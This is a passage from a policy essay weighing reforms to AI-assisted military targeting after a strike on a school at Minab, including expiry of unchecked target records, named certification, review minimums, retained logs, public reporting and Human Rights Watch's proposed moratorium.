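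A stricter measure would block the use of any record that nobody has checked within a set period, such as two years. This would have stopped the Minab strike until someone looked at the building again, provided the period ran from the last real check of the building's use. Staff reportedly reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and if each review had restarted the period, the record would have looked current. A valid check would need to cite something outside the file, such as a dated image or a public listing.

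The military's main objection would be that a block could remove hundreds of targets just as a war begins. Regular checks in peacetime would prevent most of that. Suppose a command keeps 10,000 buildings on file, an analyst needs 30 minutes to check one, and 0.5 percent of the buildings change use each year. If staff check every building once every T years and always notice a change, the average number of outdated entries is approximately:

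10,000 × 0.005 × T / 2

We divide by two because, on an average day, half the interval has passed since a typical building was last checked.

| Time between checks | Analyst hours per year | Outdated entries on an average day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 500 | 250 |
| 5 years | 1,000 | 125 |
| 1 year | 5,000 | 25 |
| 3 months | 20,000 | 6 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how the workload grows with more frequent checks. Annual checks would take two or three full-time analysts and remove nine-tenths of the outdated entries that checks every ten years would leave. Checks every three months would take about ten analysts and remove only 19 more outdated entries. A command could therefore check everything once a year and recheck the buildings on the list for the first days of a war.

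Commanders would still need a way to override the block when an old target becomes urgent. The override should apply to one target at a time and require a written reason. If one order could release the whole list, commanders under the same pressure as in February would probably give it.

### Names, time and specialists

A target file contains separate claims about where the building is, what it is used for, and who is likely to be inside. One proposal is to attach a named officer, a date and a source to each claim. In Belgrade, this would have shown senior officers that the location was an estimate. At Minab, an officer asked to certify that the building was still a naval facility would have needed recent evidence, or would have had to admit there was none.

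An officer might copy the previous certification, so the rule would have to require a new source each time. The named officer might also become a convenient person to blame, as Elish warned. To be fair to officers, the military would have to give them enough time to check and the power to refuse. They should certify what they looked at and when, since nobody can guarantee what is inside a distant building. Commanders may object that signatures slow the work, but staff could complete those for fixed targets months before a war. The names could stay classified.

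A minimum review time would have made more difference in Gaza than at Minab. If the minimum had been ten minutes per name, a hundred Israeli officers would have needed about eight working days to review Lavender's 37,000 names. They could have used the extra time to look at the evidence behind a score. At Minab, a minimum would have helped only if reviewers had used the time to consult a source outside the file.

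The usual objection to a minimum review time is that some targets, such as mobile missile launchers, disappear within minutes. The minimum could therefore apply only to fixed sites, such as a school. It would be easy to evade, because an officer can leave a file open while doing something else, so supervisors would need to check what reviewers found as well as how long they took.

Restoring the civilian-harm teams would address the lack of outside evidence more directly, because they look for civilians while target developers look for military objectives. The teams could have searched the area around the base for schools and updated the no-strike list. But the list was already out of date before the cuts, so restoring the old staffing level might not be enough. The teams would also need to see target lists early and have the authority to hold a target until someone answered their questions.

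Hegseth objects to such staff partly because he wants the military to concentrate on lethality. But missiles fired at a school destroy nothing of military value, and the strike has brought the United States lawsuits, a UN finding of a war crime and months of questions from Congress. A few dozen specialists cost little compared with a campaign of more than 13,500 strikes.

### Keeping records and publishing findings

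Retained logs would mainly help investigators after a strike and would probably not have stopped the missiles. They might also make officers more careful if they expected someone to read the logs. The Senate draft's requirement to keep the data and logic behind each selection would preserve much of this information, if the final law applies it to software like Maven as well as to weapons.

The military already holds the intelligence behind such logs and could keep the logs private. That should ease concerns among officials, who might reasonably worry that an enemy could obtain the logs and identify intelligence sources. Storage is also unlikely to be a serious obstacle, since Maven reportedly tags every piece of data already.

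The proposed repository of near misses could do more to prevent future mistakes. Whenever an analyst discovered before a strike that a school or clinic was listed as a military building, the report would go into the repository. After a few months, officials could estimate how many entries were wrong and which regions or types of building had the most errors. Nobody has published such an estimate, and without one a commander cannot know whether releasing a thousand unchecked files is likely to lead to one mistaken strike or 20. Analysts would report errors only if they could do so without fear of punishment.

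A publication requirement would apply even later in the process. A law could require the Pentagon to release an unclassified account of any strike that kills more than a set number of civilians within, say, 90 days, and to give Congress the full report. Although such a law could not have saved the children in Minab, it would have prevented officials from holding the findings until after an election, and other commands could have learned from them during the war.

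The strongest military objection to publishing an account of a mistaken strike is secrecy. A law could address this by letting officials withhold particular facts, as they did in the public account of the Belgrade bombing, while still requiring them to explain the error. Some lawyers would add that publication can prejudice a criminal trial. That could justify delaying witness statements, but not the whole account when nobody has been charged.

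### A moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the UN exchanges in June, makes the most far-reaching proposal, an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". Governments would lift it only after ensuring that the systems do not rely on unreliable data, that people can follow how the systems reach their results, and that the speed and number of decisions stay within what human users can handle.

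This would have saved the school only if a slower process had left the naval compound off the first day's list. The condition about unreliable data is more relevant to Minab than the ban, because it would have required someone to deal with the old Iranian records before connecting them to a faster system.

Military leaders object that a country that pauses will fall behind those that do not. The June memorandum states that competitors are using AI with little regard for human oversight, and presents faster adoption as a way to protect American troops. A moratorium would also remove a possible protection for civilians, since the software that finds targets can also detect signs of civilians, such as a playground. Human Rights Watch's briefing may allow this second use, because a program that only gives reasons to hold back a strike is arguably not the basis for a decision to attack. However,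 the briefing does not state that exception explicitly.

Human Rights Watch's most persuasive argument is its reply on speed. The time available affects which precautions are feasible, but an attacker should not be able to "manufacture the very time pressure" that it later uses as an excuse. This applies closely to a war whose starting date the attackers chose, but less well to a country under attack, which may have to use whatever helps it respond in time. The organization also argues that militaries are using these systems before testing them properly, and that data from one war may be a poor guide to how a system will perform in another.

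No major military power is likely to accept a complete moratorium soon. A narrower version would let a command use AI to propose fixed targets only if someone had recently confirmed from an outside source what each building was. This rule would be easier to adopt and to check. The military could still use the software against moving launchers, where its speed matters most, and the Minab school would have stayed off the list until someone had looked at it.
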